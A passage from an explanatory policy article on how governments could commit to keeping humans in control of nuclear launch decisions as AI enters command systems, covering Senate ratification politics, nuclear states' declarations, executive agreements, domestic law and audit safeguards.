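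*The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 article by Sarah Kreps and colleagues that Perry World House cites, examines what presidents have to offer in return for Senate approval. A president needs the votes of some senators who doubt the agreement, and those senators can ask for something in return, such as more spending on weapons. They tend to demand more from a president with a reputation as a dove, because they are less willing to take a dove's word than a hawk's that the deal is safe.

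New START, for example, was meant to limit nuclear forces but also helped to finance their renewal. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, but only after the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

A treaty on nuclear command could require similar concessions. Senators worried about falling behind China might demand more money for AI in missile warning, or a written assurance that the treaty would never apply to it. By Kreps and colleagues' reasoning, Trump could win approval with fewer concessions than a Democrat, since few Republican senators would accuse him of being soft on China. He has shown no sign of wanting to try. Perry World House adds that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could keep governments from carrying out treaties,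 or from negotiating them at all. It is therefore looking for measures that different leaders in Washington might accept.

### Between a declaration and a treaty

Governments have several ways to add to the Lima statement without needing the votes of 67 US senators. The simplest would be for each nuclear-armed state to make the same promise separately, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991. All but Israel and North Korea have already issued some wording of their own, and the Arms Control Association has collected it.

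| State | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | What the human must know or do |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Whether a human must order each launch |
| China, 2025 | Humans bear "ultimate responsibility", and weapons systems stay under human control | Who has to act at the moment of launch |
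| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Whether this covers warning and advice |
| France, 2026 | Refers back to its 2022 promise with Britain and the United States | Which actions are "critical" |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Everything before and after the decision |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over nuclear use | Whether it has bound its own forces |

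The Russian entry is the most surprising, given how firmly Russia has opposed declarations on this subject. Its report to the NPT conference described its own practice and made no promise to anyone, which may be why Russia could include the sentence. Russia might find it easier to publish the same words as the United States and China separately than to sign a joint declaration. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin was comfortable describing the Shenzhen declaration as a text that would not force countries to comply.

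If governments used the same wording in their declarations, outsiders could notice if one later weakened its own. The declarations would help more if the governments also adopted something like Jiang's shared definition. For example, they could all say that a launch requires an order from a living person, given after the crisis has begun. That would rule out a president switching on an automatic system and leaving it to decide, a case the Lima wording does not settle.

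An executive agreement would go further than a declaration. A US president can conclude some international agreements without the Senate's consent, and these bind the United States under international law just as a treaty does. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which obliges Washington and Moscow to guard against unauthorised launches, took this form. The two governments could add a sentence on human launch authority to it, and the United States and China could conclude a similar agreement of their own.

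American law limits what the executive can promise by declaration. A 1961 arms control statute forbids it to commit the country to limiting its forces "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or legislation. A promise that only humans may order a launch would probably be allowed, because it would not take away anything the forces have. A limit on warning software might not be, but Congress could approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the 1972 freeze on missile launchers.

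An executive agreement would create a legal duty, and it could include annual meetings and a notice period for withdrawal. It would not solve the problem of inspection, and a later president could end it. But a government would have to announce that it was leaving, which it doesn't have to do when it lets a commitment in a summit statement lapse.

Domestic law could do more to bind the armed forces. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra argues for writing human-in-the-loop oversight into formal rules. The American provision of 2024 is only a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Under such a law, a president would have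 to persuade Congress to change the law before funding an automatic launcher.

Rivals might reasonably find a law of this kind more convincing than a speech, because officers and contractors who broke it would risk punishment and Congress would control the money. Such a law would be less convincing in Russia or China, where courts and legislatures seldom restrain the leadership and journalists cannot freely investigate the armed forces. A published Chinese rule would still give officers there something to cite if a contractor proposed removing them from a launch procedure.

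The rules would also need to set out practical safeguards. Kimball suggests keeping early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and forbidding AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets. The separation is concrete enough to write into an engineering standard. The ban on target selection would face more resistance because planners may want that capability. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

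The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices, to show that rules like these are working. Foreign auditors would face the same secrecy that has kept inspectors out of command centres, but domestic auditors need not. The US Government Accountability Office already examines classified American weapons programmes and publishes what it can, so Congress could ask it to check whether a human still has to act before a launch. Russia and China have no comparable body that publishes criticism of their nuclear forces, so their rivals would have to decide how much to believe the Russian and Chinese armed forces' reviews of themselves.
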